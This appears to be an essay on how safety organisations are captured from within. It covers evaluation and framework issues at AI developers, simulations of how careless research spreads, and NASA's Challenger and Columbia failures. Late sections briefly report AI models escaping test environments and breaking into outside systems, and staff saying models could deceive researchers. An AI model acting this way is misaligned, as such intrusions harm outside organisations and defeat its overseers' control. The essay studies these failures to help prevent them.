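# How safety-focused research organisations are captured from within, and how to prevent it

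## What it means for a research organisation to be captured from within

Internal capture happens when control over an organisation's safety decisions passes to insiders whose work those decisions should restrain. The term adapts regulatory capture, an idea from the study of government in which an industry comes to control the agency that oversees it. Internal capture can happen without any outsider's involvement, whether in a laboratory, a space agency or an AI company, and the people who cause it may mean no harm.

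A hypothetical laboratory studies dangerous pathogens. Its charter puts containment before results, and its handbook says every group should spend two weeks testing a new strain before sharing it with the rest of the building. The fastest group skips the test, and nothing goes wrong. It publishes twice as often as neighbouring groups and wins larger grants. Three years later, the director needs people with strong research records for the panel that approves containment plans, and picks two senior members of that group. They have never seen the test find anything, because they never ran it, so they regard it as a formality. They approve plans that omit it, although nobody has lied or taken a bribe and the charter still puts containment first.

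### Three conditions

What happened in this laboratory counts as internal capture because it meets three conditions: the organisation has a stated safety purpose, its decisions have moved away from that purpose, and the insiders who control those decisions gain from the change.

An organisation can be captured in this sense only if it has a stated safety purpose to be diverted from. A company that never promised caution may be reckless, but it has not been captured. A safety purpose also makes an organisation unusually easy to misjudge from inside. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes the mission of such research as preventive, meaning that it succeeds when certain harms never occur. A director can therefore see the papers a group produces but not the checks it omits, and if he rewards what he can see, he will tend to reward speed. Outside correction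 may also be scarce. In a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment (the problem of keeping the aims and behaviour of capable AI systems compatible with human values), Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. One person coded the sample, which is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28 per cent.

An organisation counts as captured only if its decisions move away from safety, whether or not its documents change. A laboratory can stop acting on its charter without changing a word of it. It can also replace a check with a better one, which is not a move away from safety.

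Gain can mean money, but also publications, promotion, a launch on schedule or the survival of a favourite project. The two panel members in the example no longer work at the bench, but they still have a stake because restoring the test would cast doubt on their own best-known results. Capture requires that the same people benefit from lax checks and control them. A group that would benefit but has no say over the checks is only tempted. If a panel with no stake in the outcome decides badly, it has made an error rather than been captured.

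### Companies that write their own safety rules

Much of the current argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or computing power. Because the frontier moves, a safety rule that suited last year's models may suit this year's badly, so a developer can often give a respectable reason for rewriting its rules.

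An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or deceive its users. The developer or an outside body runs it before or after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most such evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers have tried to correct for this by testing versions of a model that lack the usual refusals, giving the model tools, or slightly altering its internal weights. These methods take time. Whoever decides how hard to push the model has a good deal of control over the result, and can use it without falsifying any data.

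A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Much of it consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, under which the developer takes a particular step if a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. Usually the developer evaluates the model, adds safeguards, and then either analyses the remaining risk or produces a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) mentions releases that crossed the thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and so triggered stronger protections.

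These frameworks began as promises by companies, sixteen of which agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess their models' risks across the whole life cycle, including before deployment, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that statutes, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, increasingly require such frameworks. It also cites a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Of twelve published policies, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, eight gave conditions for halting development, and all twelve had some accountability mechanism.

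Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers define, conduct and enforce the evaluations and policies that should constrain their own releases. Insiders therefore control these checks from the start. That alone isn't capture, since they may use this control well, but there is less to prevent them from misusing it.

### Failures that look similar

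Regulatory capture differs from capture from within because the captor is outside the body that makes the decision. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler proposed that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. (Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".) In one of his examples, American railways in the early 1930s were losing short-haul freight to lorries. Texas and Louisiana limited lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, to a payload of 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 pounds for lorries that served only one. The railways had to get these limits from a legislature, whereas a group inside a laboratory can get the equivalent through ordinary promotion.

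Goal displacement comes from too much loyalty to a rule. In a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials learn to follow procedures as a means to an end and gradually come to treat the procedures as the end. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The naturalisation bureau held up Balchen's American citizenship because the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence. Merton thought pride of craft and attachment to routine probably explained more of this rigidity than vested interest did. Captors, by contrast, have too little loyalty to the rule, because it keeps them from something they want. Both problems can occur in the same organisation, since a captured laboratory may go on filing containment forms that nobody reads.

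Drift is a gradual weakening of safety practice that nobody decided on as a whole. Capture often happens through drift, but drift can also happen without benefiting anyone. For example, a technician who knows why a test takes two weeks retires, her successor works from an incomplete manual, and the test ends up taking four days. If no group both gained from the change and controlled it, drift alone explains it.

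A laboratory can be captured without committing research fraud, because all the results it publishes may be true. The US federal rule on research misconduct (Federal Register, 2024), which applies to allegations from 1 January 2026, defines fabrication as making up data or results. Falsification includes changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the definition excludes "honest error or differences of opinion" (quoted in Report on Research Compliance, 2024). The rule also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community, so once a whole field has given up a check, a scientist who omits it no longer departs from accepted practice.

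An openly argued change of policy is the hardest thing to distinguish from capture. Organisations learn, and some old checks should be removed. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) treats deregulation as less likely to be capture when it comes through elections than when a regulator starts it. A research organisation has no voters, so the nearest substitute is somebody who can refuse the change and has nothing to gain from it, perhaps an independent board or a public funder. If such a body heard the case and agreed, the change is not capture, even if it later proves to be bad policy. Publishing the reasons for a change isn't enough, because the people who benefit from it may have excellent arguments for it.

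### What would prove it

Carpenter and Moss criticised the habit of blaming almost every regulatory failure on capture. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a prominent corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the young federal body that supervised the railways. Olney reasoned that the older the commission grew, the more it would take the railways' view. Later scholars repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the railways had captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested observer expected them to.

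Their own standard is much stricter. Anyone who alleges regulatory capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, and show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry. They should also show that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Benefit to the industry proves little by itself, since mistakes, coincidence and bureaucratic drift can all produce it, and a motive isn't enough either. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished American airline regulator that they consider the closest case, doesn't clearly meet the standard, because they find proof of the industry's part "elusive".

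For a single organisation, the standard requires evidence of its original purpose, the shift away from that purpose, and the actions and interests of those who caused the shift.

In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested inferring the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed, as a practical shortcut. For a research organisation, the equivalent text is its charter, mandate or published safety framework. The text must be specific enough for some conduct to contradict it, as with a pledge to run a named test before every release. A pledge to "put safety first" is too vague because it is compatible with nearly anything.

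Identifying a shift requires comparing earlier and later decisions about similar hazards. The shift must also recur. Carpenter and Moss describe regulation that moves consistently or repeatedly, so a single exception is not enough.

To establish who caused the shift, the adapted standard has to drop Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the industry knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest. Inside an organisation, that requirement would rule out some of the most important cases. Barkett and colleagues describe the engineers and managers who approved the last flight of the space shuttle *Challenger* as competent people who sincerely believed that the launch was safe. The adapted standard therefore requires establishing who made the decision, what they stood to gain, and whether it would have gone the same way without them, but not that they planned the shift. This makes false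 accusations easier, which Carpenter and Moss set out to prevent. Nearly everyone at a company gains a little when a product ships on time, so a fair finding needs a stake particular to the people who decided, and records that connect their decision to the shift.

Capture also comes in degrees. In what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, special interests reduce the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than it would be without any. In strong capture, the public would be better served by abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely. By analogy, a safety laboratory with a weakly captured approval panel may still be worth keeping and repairing.

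Accusers usually have weaker evidence. They point to researchers who have resigned, a promise the organisation has broken, or an accident. A resignation shows that somebody disagreed, but that person may have been wrong or merely outvoted. A broken promise can show that the organisation changed, but not who caused the change or whether the promise was sensible. Barkett and colleagues, who believe that standards at AI developers are eroding, concede that both the departures and the revised policies are also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They propose a partial test, in which revisions that reflect learning should follow new safety information and revisions that reflect erosion should follow competitive events. But a rival's new model can be both a commercial threat and new information about what models can do, so timing will distinguish only some of the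 cases.

Accidents are weaker evidence than people expect, because a careful organisation can have one and a careless organisation can go years without one. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) studied incidents from 2026 in which AI agents reached real outside systems during training or evaluation. They claim only that organisational and criminological theories plausibly apply, partly because researchers can study only the incidents that are disclosed. A developer that reports its failures will look worse than one that doesn't. These kinds of evidence are more useful together, as when a broken promise establishes the shift and a former employee can say who brought it about and what they wanted.

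### Five routes

Cases from spaceflight, nuclear and biological laboratories, and AI companies illustrate five routes to capture. First, rewards for quick results can fill senior posts with less careful people even if nobody cheats, as in the invented laboratory. Second, staff can come to accept an anomaly because no disaster has followed it (normalisation of deviance), while the way the organisation divides work and reporting keeps the warning from the people who decide (structural secrecy). Third, cautious people can leave, so fewer people object to the next doubtful decision. Fourth, reviewers can depend on the people they review for pay, careers or access. This is one reason for separation of duties, which means dividing a critical task so that nobody can both do the work and approve it. Fifth, the people bound by a rule can rewrite it.

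## How careless work can spread without cheating

In the invented pathogen laboratory, nobody set out to weaken containment. The group that skipped a test published more, and the director promoted people from it. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes a computer simulation of much the same process. In the simulation, research methods could get worse across a whole field even if every scientist was honest and nobody changed their methods to get ahead, provided that careers depended mainly on how much people published.

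Their argument uses Darwin's three conditions for natural selection. Research methods vary between laboratories. Some methods lead to more publications, and so to more jobs and grants. Methods also pass from one generation to the next, because students learn them from their supervisors and take them to their own laboratories. A habit that helps people publish will therefore spread even if nobody adopted it for that reason.

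Publication counts seem to weigh heavily in hiring. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, the French national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

### How the simulation works

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, most of which are false. Each laboratory has a level of effort, meaning the care it takes to avoid mistakes, and effort takes time. The rule for output is:

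h = 1 − η log10(e)

Here h is the probability that a laboratory starts a new study in a given period, e is its effort on a scale from 1 to 100, and η (eta) is a constant that sets how strongly effort slows the work. With η set at 0.2, every tenfold increase in effort lowers h by 0.2. A laboratory at effort 1 starts a study in every period, and one at effort 100 does so in 60 per cent of them.

The rule for false positives is:

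α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Here α is the probability that a laboratory finds support for a false hypothesis, and W is its power, the probability that it finds support for a true one. Raising power also raises α unless effort rises too. A laboratory that declares every hypothesis true never misses a real effect, so W is 1, but it is wrong about every false hypothesis, so α is also 1 regardless of effort. When W is below 1, more effort reduces α.

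A laboratory can publish any positive result about a new hypothesis but no negative ones. After each period, the program picks ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest, then picks ten at random again and copies the one with the most credit from its publications. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort, with a one in a hundred chance of a small random change, equally likely to be up or down, so no laboratory ever chooses to be less careful.

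In the published runs, power is 0.8 and 10 per cent of hypotheses are true. For a laboratory at effort 75, α is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × 75), or 0.05. Of every 100 hypotheses it tests, the 10 true ones give 8 positive results and the 90 false ones give 4.5, so 36 per cent of its positive results are false. It starts a study in only about 62 per cent of periods, so it gets about 0.08 positive results per period. At effort 1, α is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67, so 100 hypotheses give 8 true positives and 60 false ones, and the laboratory starts a study in every period.

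| Effort | Studies per period | False-positive rate (α) | Positive results per period | Share of positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.62 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. It runs only 1.6 times as many studies, so speed explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the advantage comes from false positives, which look the same as real discoveries on a list of publications. It also makes more real discoveries per period, 0.08 against 0.05, so a hiring panel that counted the findings that later held up, but not the failures, would still prefer the least careful laboratory.

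All laboratories began at effort 75. When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and let effort vary, average effort fell and the share of false findings rose. When they held effort constant and let power vary, power and the false positive rate (α) both rose to 1, so every study gave a positive result. They call that case unrealistic because no research group could get away with it.

### Why replication and penalties did not stop the decline

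Having laboratories repeat one another's studies did not stop effort from falling in Smaldino and McElreath's model. They first made the incentives for replication as strong as they reasonably could. A laboratory could publish any replication for half the credit of a new finding, and if another group failed to replicate one of its own findings, it lost 100 times the credit that finding had earned. Effort still collapsed. When they fixed the share of replications at a quarter, and later at half, of all studies, effort declined more slowly.

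One of the original replication results was wrong. The 2016 paper reported that laboratories gradually came to devote about 8 per cent of their studies to replication. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how a programmer rebuilt the simulation from its written description, without the original authors' help. Comparing the two versions revealed a coding error that had kept every laboratory replicating at its starting rate of 1 per cent. With the error fixed, replication rose to nearly 100 per cent of studies after about 730,000 periods, because a careless replication was an easy way to publish. It fell again once effort was so low that new positive results were even easier to get. By the end, α had reached 0.67, the value the formula gives for effort 1. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a correction and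 said that their conclusions stood.

The corrected result is more worrying for safety than the original because, for a time, the laboratories that did the most checking were replacing careful research with quick checks. The same could happen in an organisation that rewards people for the number of safety reviews they complete.

Smaldino and McElreath ran a simpler version to find out why such a harsh penalty failed. It had no copying, and half the laboratories worked at effort 75 and half at effort 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories could do better on average. But some careless ones escaped the penalty by luck, and these included the highest scorers. The full simulation copies high scorers, including the lucky careless ones. Similarly, a penalty can leave most careless people worse off and still have little effect on who reaches the top. Smaldino and McElreath don't recommend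 harsh penalties anyway, since good research sometimes fails to replicate too.

Random audits might do better, because an auditor can check a laboratory's methods without waiting for a finding to fail. In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) reproduced the decline in the simulation, then added audits to see whether these could prevent it. The researchers were cautiously optimistic.

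### Evidence from published research

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of the process in real research by examining statistical power, the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. This measure is narrower than W in the simulation, which covers everything a laboratory does to reach a conclusion. Methodologists have complained about low statistical power since at least 1962, when the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a widely cited criticism of it.

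Smaldino and McElreath took 25 reviews of statistical power from two older surveys and found 19 more by searching papers that cited one of those surveys. The 44 reviews covered social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Power showed no sign of improvement over the period.

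Decades of advice had evidently made little difference. Career incentives that select for poor methods could explain this, but there are two simpler explanations. Researchers may run small studies on purpose because they are cheap, or they may misunderstand the statistics. Smaldino and McElreath suspect a mixture and concede that the evidence can't settle the matter. The survey also doesn't test the simulation directly, since the main runs held power constant and let effort fall. Higginson and Munafò reached a related conclusion with a separate model, summarised in *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process*. In their model, research groups did best for themselves by pursuing novel results in small studies with power of only 10 to 40 per cent.

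### Changing who gets the money

If selection causes the decline, changing what institutions select for should slow it. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) examines what funders could achieve while universities keep hiring by publication count. In its version of the simulation, every study costs money and laboratories must win grants to continue.

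When funders gave grants to the laboratories with the most publications, false findings multiplied. A pure lottery slowed the increase but left false findings no less common in the end, because hiring still favoured output. Funding the laboratories with the lowest false-positive rates kept false findings rare, especially when grants were small and laboratories had to keep winning them.

Funders can rarely measure care so exactly, so the results for a modified lottery are more useful. *Research Funding* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) had proposed that reviewers pick the strongest applications and then draw lots among them. Smaldino and colleagues simulated a version that excluded only laboratories with a false-positive rate of 30 per cent or more, six times the starting rate. In many cases, even this lax minimum standard cut the share of false findings by 60 per cent compared with a pure lottery.

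Better peer review was less effective. Without funding for careful work, it noticeably reduced false findings only when reviewers caught almost every error. Very good but imperfect review made the published literature more reliable but left the laboratories as careless as before, because those that submitted more papers still published more. Similarly, a safety check just before release might stop most dangerous products without making the teams that build them any more careful.

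These results are probably too hopeful for safety work. To keep the 2019 model simple, Smaldino and colleagues dropped the rule that care takes time, and they expect restoring it to weaken the remedies. People want to skip many safety checks mainly because the checks take time.

### When the model applies to safety

The simulation models false findings, which are a different kind of failure from skipped safety checks. But the same process can spread skipped checks if skipping them raises visible output, the people who decide promotions can't tell that checks were skipped, and the resulting harm comes late or falls on others.

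Skipping a check raises output when the check takes time, as with the two-week pathogen test or a thorough test of what an AI model can do. But the gain may be much smaller than in the simulation, where most of the careless laboratory's advantage came from false positives. Safety work has a close equivalent to these false positives only where people get credit for declaring something safe. A team that tests AI models lightly will pass more of them, just as a careless laboratory finds support for more hypotheses. Elsewhere, skipping checks mainly saves time.

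Some precautions don't reduce output at all. A commenter in *ai arms race*, on the forum LessWrong, suggested that developers have to make their systems safe in at least some respects if they are to work in the real world. An AI model that often deletes its users' files will not sell. Selection should therefore preserve such precautions and weaken those against rare harms, which most customers never encounter.

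Whether managers can see skipped checks probably matters most, since detecting carelessness even roughly was enough to reduce the damage in the 2019 simulations. A director can see much more than a journal editor, because she can read laboratory logs, ask for test records and talk to the people who ran the tests. Skipped checks should therefore be fairly easy to find in a small organisation if someone looks. In a large one, senior managers may depend on summaries written by the teams they are judging.

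Some testimony about this comes from AI companies. In November 2026, at least 24 sources at OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that researchers could not control the most advanced models, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026). Some added that executives were out of touch with the scale of the risks. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that holding a model back from release while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe". Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* covers the same interviews and mentions employees who feared executives would put profit before safety.

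Those are different complaints. Executives who don't understand the risks may promote careless teams without realising it, much as happens in the simulation. If they understand the risks and choose profit, showing them more test records would not change their decision. Neither complaint establishes that teams left particular checks undone without managers noticing.

Outsiders see even less. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning had warned that AI companies had often run models internally without safeguards. If so, outside pressure may do little to correct what managers miss, but the warning does not show whether managers knew about this.

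Careless work spreads less easily when it promptly harms the team responsible. A technician who mishandles a dangerous culture may infect herself, and her colleagues will remember it. In the AI incidents of 2026, by contrast, other organisations suffered the intrusions and the developers found out late. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounts that OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that several days passed before OpenAI realised. Anthropic then investigated its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations, in some cases as early as April. Still, the delays were days or months rather than decades, so a company can hold the incidents against those responsible if it wants to.

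Even where all this holds, the simulation can't show how fast safety practice would decline. It ran for a million periods, or about 10,000 average laboratory lifetimes, which is more time than any company has. Real habits can change much faster than the simulated ones, though. Smaldino and McElreath expect the decline to speed up when people deliberately copy successful colleagues, which the simulated laboratories never do. Careful people may also leave before anyone replaces them, as safety staff did at OpenAI and specialists did at Los Alamos.

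The same process can also favour careful researchers. Smaldino and McElreath point out that a good deal of rigorous science survives, partly because many hiring committees care about quality and colleagues respect careful work. An organisation that promotes people for finding problems would select for caution.

### Whom AI laboratories reward

Outsiders can't easily tell whether selection at AI developers favours careful or careless work. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, released video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The interviews include the claim that laboratories celebrate people who build models more than people who urge caution. If that is right, building models brings status in these companies much as publishing does in universities.

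This evidence is testimony from a small and skewed sample. According to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews, and only one of the 12 people had worked at Anthropic. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Safety staff can readily see who gets praised, but they also have an interest in saying that their own work deserves more of it. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind raised the opposite worry in her interview, telling viewers to distrust what she says because the laboratory pays her.

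Other reporting is consistent with this claim but adds only a little support. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, researchers told Huo (2026) that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) cautions that the vague warnings Axios heard from insiders are "impossible to validate or appraise". The claim about rewards is easier to check than a forecast of catastrophe, at least for someone with access to personnel records. A company could compare the later pay and promotion of people who delayed a release with those of similar colleagues who shipped on time.

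### Competition between developers

Competition between companies can raise the reward for speed within them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so taking more care makes a team safer if it wins but less likely to win. Suppose that the maximum capability is 1, that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that each would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams then settle at a safety level where none can gain by changing its own level alone. This level is 0.5 with two teams and 0.2 with five, so the chance of disaster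 rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The risk falls if the teams are less hostile to one another, and it is lowest when none of them knows any team's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability counts for enough, extra teams reduce the danger because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that has no need to cut corners. The model treats each team as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out promotions and budgets. But a company that is losing such a race can improve its score at once by lowering s, which gives its managers a reason to favour whichever internal group finishes first.

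## NASA: accepted anomalies and an independent engineering authority

In the simulations, standards fell because careless laboratories replaced careful ones, but at NASA experienced engineers and managers lowered their own standards by accepting a little more damage after each safe flight. They accepted damage to rubber seals before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, and damage from insulating foam before *Columbia* was lost in 2003.

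### The O-rings

The contractor Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments. Two rubber seals called O-rings closed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first.

After some flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the O-rings. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote the best-known study of the accident, says that the first time this happened, they ran tests, thought they knew the cause and accepted the damage. The next launch went well, but the erosion returned a few launches later. The second ring held each time, so NASA waived its O-ring requirements rather than stop flying and redesign the joint. Engineers also added a heat-resistant putty. Such fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case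 Study*, NASA came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk.

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected freezing temperatures for *Challenger*'s launch the next morning. NASA's shuttles had flown 24 missions without a failure. In an emergency teleconference, Thiokol's engineers warned NASA that the O-rings could fail in the cold and argued against launching. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

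Barkett and colleagues point out that the burden of proof had reversed. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but now anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. Thiokol's engineers didn't have enough data to do that, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that nobody had analysed the flight history carefully enough to provide it. Once an organisation has accepted an anomaly, few people have a reason to do such an analysis.

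### How a departure becomes normal

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In *System Effects*, she describes it as starting with a decision to accept something unexpected, which can be quite reasonable. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and every flight produced anomalies in many of its parts, so engineers could not treat each one as an emergency. If the flight then returns safely, the decision becomes a precedent for the next one.

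Later evidence may not correct the mistake. At NASA, a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage went beyond what they had accepted, but in circumstances so unusual that they did not expect it to happen again. When damage became frequent, they took the pattern as a sign that the machine was working as predicted. The people who had publicly approved earlier flights found it harder to change their minds, and newcomers learned that this was how NASA did things. Only outsiders, looking back after the accident, saw a series of departures from the rules.

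NASA's Flight Readiness Review should have interrupted this process. Before each launch, reviewers at four levels examined the engineers' risk assessments in open, deliberately adversarial meetings. But the most senior reviewers depended on the project groups for information and analysis. When a group judged the erosion safe, the next level based its own assessment on that conclusion. Each approval made the judgement look better supported, although nobody had tested it again.

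Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. The way NASA divided its work kept the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the erosion was, even though nobody hid it and everyone at the agency knew about it. NASA's own safety staff could not run independent tests that might have challenged the engineers. An outside safety panel was more independent but visited too rarely to notice a problem that the engineers did not consider serious.

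NASA was less likely to pause flights because it needed to keep to its schedule, partly to secure its annual funding from Congress. It still stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for a long study of a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

Vaughan rejected the common assumption that NASA's managers understood the danger and took a chance to protect the schedule. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'". Engineers as well as managers believed it was safe to fly, because they had analysed the damage and later flights had returned safely. The cracked fuel duct supports her view, since managers willing to gamble with a crew to stay on schedule should have flown with that too. Her account also differs from groupthink, the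 prevailing explanation until 1996, in which overconfidence and self-censorship distort a group's decisions. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* describes how social scientists had applied that theory to the launch. Groupthink may help to explain the teleconference, but Vaughan's account also covers the years of approvals before it.

However, the evidence against her is substantial. Managers knew the rings were eroding, waived the requirement that the erosion violated, and then heard the contractor's engineers advise against launching. The presidential commission blamed flawed decisions by managers, who tended to keep problems from their superiors. It also found that NASA had taken growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time". On this view, normalisation describes how people grew comfortable with a gamble, and describing it that way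 risks excusing them.

Vaughan argues that they knew about the damage but did not see it as a danger. She also points out that the managers responsible for the flawed decisions transferred or took early retirement after the accident, yet NASA made the same kind of mistake 17 years later. If a few reckless managers had caused the first accident, removing them should have helped more than it did. This is good evidence that the organisation was at fault, but it is a weaker defence of the managers at the teleconference. They received a specific warning in time to act on it, so they could have been negligent even if they sincerely believed the launch was safe.

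The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the second accident, accepted both points. In *History As Cause*, a chapter of its report, the board insisted that individuals remain accountable for their actions but warned that NASA could not solve its problems simply through retirements, resignations or transfers.

### Foam on *Columbia*

Pieces of insulating foam often broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and struck the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. NASA's original design rules prohibited this. But over 22 years, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers came to treat foam strikes as a matter for maintenance between flights.

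NASA's last chance to reconsider the risk before *Columbia*'s final launch came two flights earlier, when foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. At the readiness review for the next flight, officials repeated earlier assessments of foam loss and approved the launch. That flight returned safely, and the review for *Columbia* did not discuss the strike. The head of the mission management team later admitted in an email that the argument for continuing to fly had been "lousy". NASA's problem database made the pattern harder to see because it included only foam strikes formally declared anomalies.

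Video of *Columbia*'s launch in January 2003 showed foam hitting the shuttle's left wing. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. The Boeing engineers who ran the model had only recently taken over the work. NASA had predicted that this handover would increase risk, but nobody asked the more experienced team for help. The engineers' briefing lasted 40 minutes, and the mission management team heard a three-minute version.

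The engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. In the part of their report that Spaceflight Now published, the investigators counted three separate requests for images and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, said in Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003) that she had never received a formal request. She also said that the subject had not come up at the team's meetings, and transcripts reviewed by CBS News confirm this.

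Her account is compatible with structural secrecy, since worried engineers emailed one another but their messages did not reach her team. The investigators nevertheless judged managers more harshly. Managers in the shuttle programme had turned down the request for images, so the engineers had to prove that the crew was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board's chairman told Congress that NASA's bureaucracy had also prevented it from accepting a government mapping agency's offer of images. He added that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome, Furniss reported for FlightGlobal. On 1 February, *Columbia* broke up during its return to Earth, and all seven crew members died.

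### Safety staff paid by the programme they checked

After *Challenger*, the presidential commission recommended a safety office that would report directly to the head of NASA and have authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. In 1990, government auditors warned that safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA did not change the arrangement. Another review repeated the complaint about independence in 1999, and a task force suggested in 2002 that an independent safety group should hold one of three "keys" needed for launch.

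The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same dependence in 2003. The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from the centres, so its budget determined how much checking it received and whether the checkers kept their jobs. One official had four roles spanning the programme, a field centre and headquarters. In one, he organised a pre-launch safety assessment for headquarters that covered his own work for the programme. During *Columbia*'s last flight, the safety staff in the key meetings were largely silent. They had few means of making an independent case, and the programme's engineers almost always had more information than they did.

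The programme had also accumulated thousands of exceptions to its own rules. Its list of critical parts included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these had waivers. More than 36 per cent of those waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years. A waiver can be sensible when engineers cannot redesign a part, but it becomes a permanent change to the standard if nobody reviews it.

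The shuttle programme therefore controlled its schedule and costs as well as its safety requirements and the waivers from them. This comes close to internal capture, though nobody had planned it, because the managers who had to deliver flights on time and within budget also controlled the checks that could stop a flight. The pressure on them came from outside NASA as well as from its leaders. The board also blamed the White House and Congress for setting ambitious goals without providing enough money, and Warwick reported that the shuttle's budget and workforce had fallen by 40 per cent in the 1990s.

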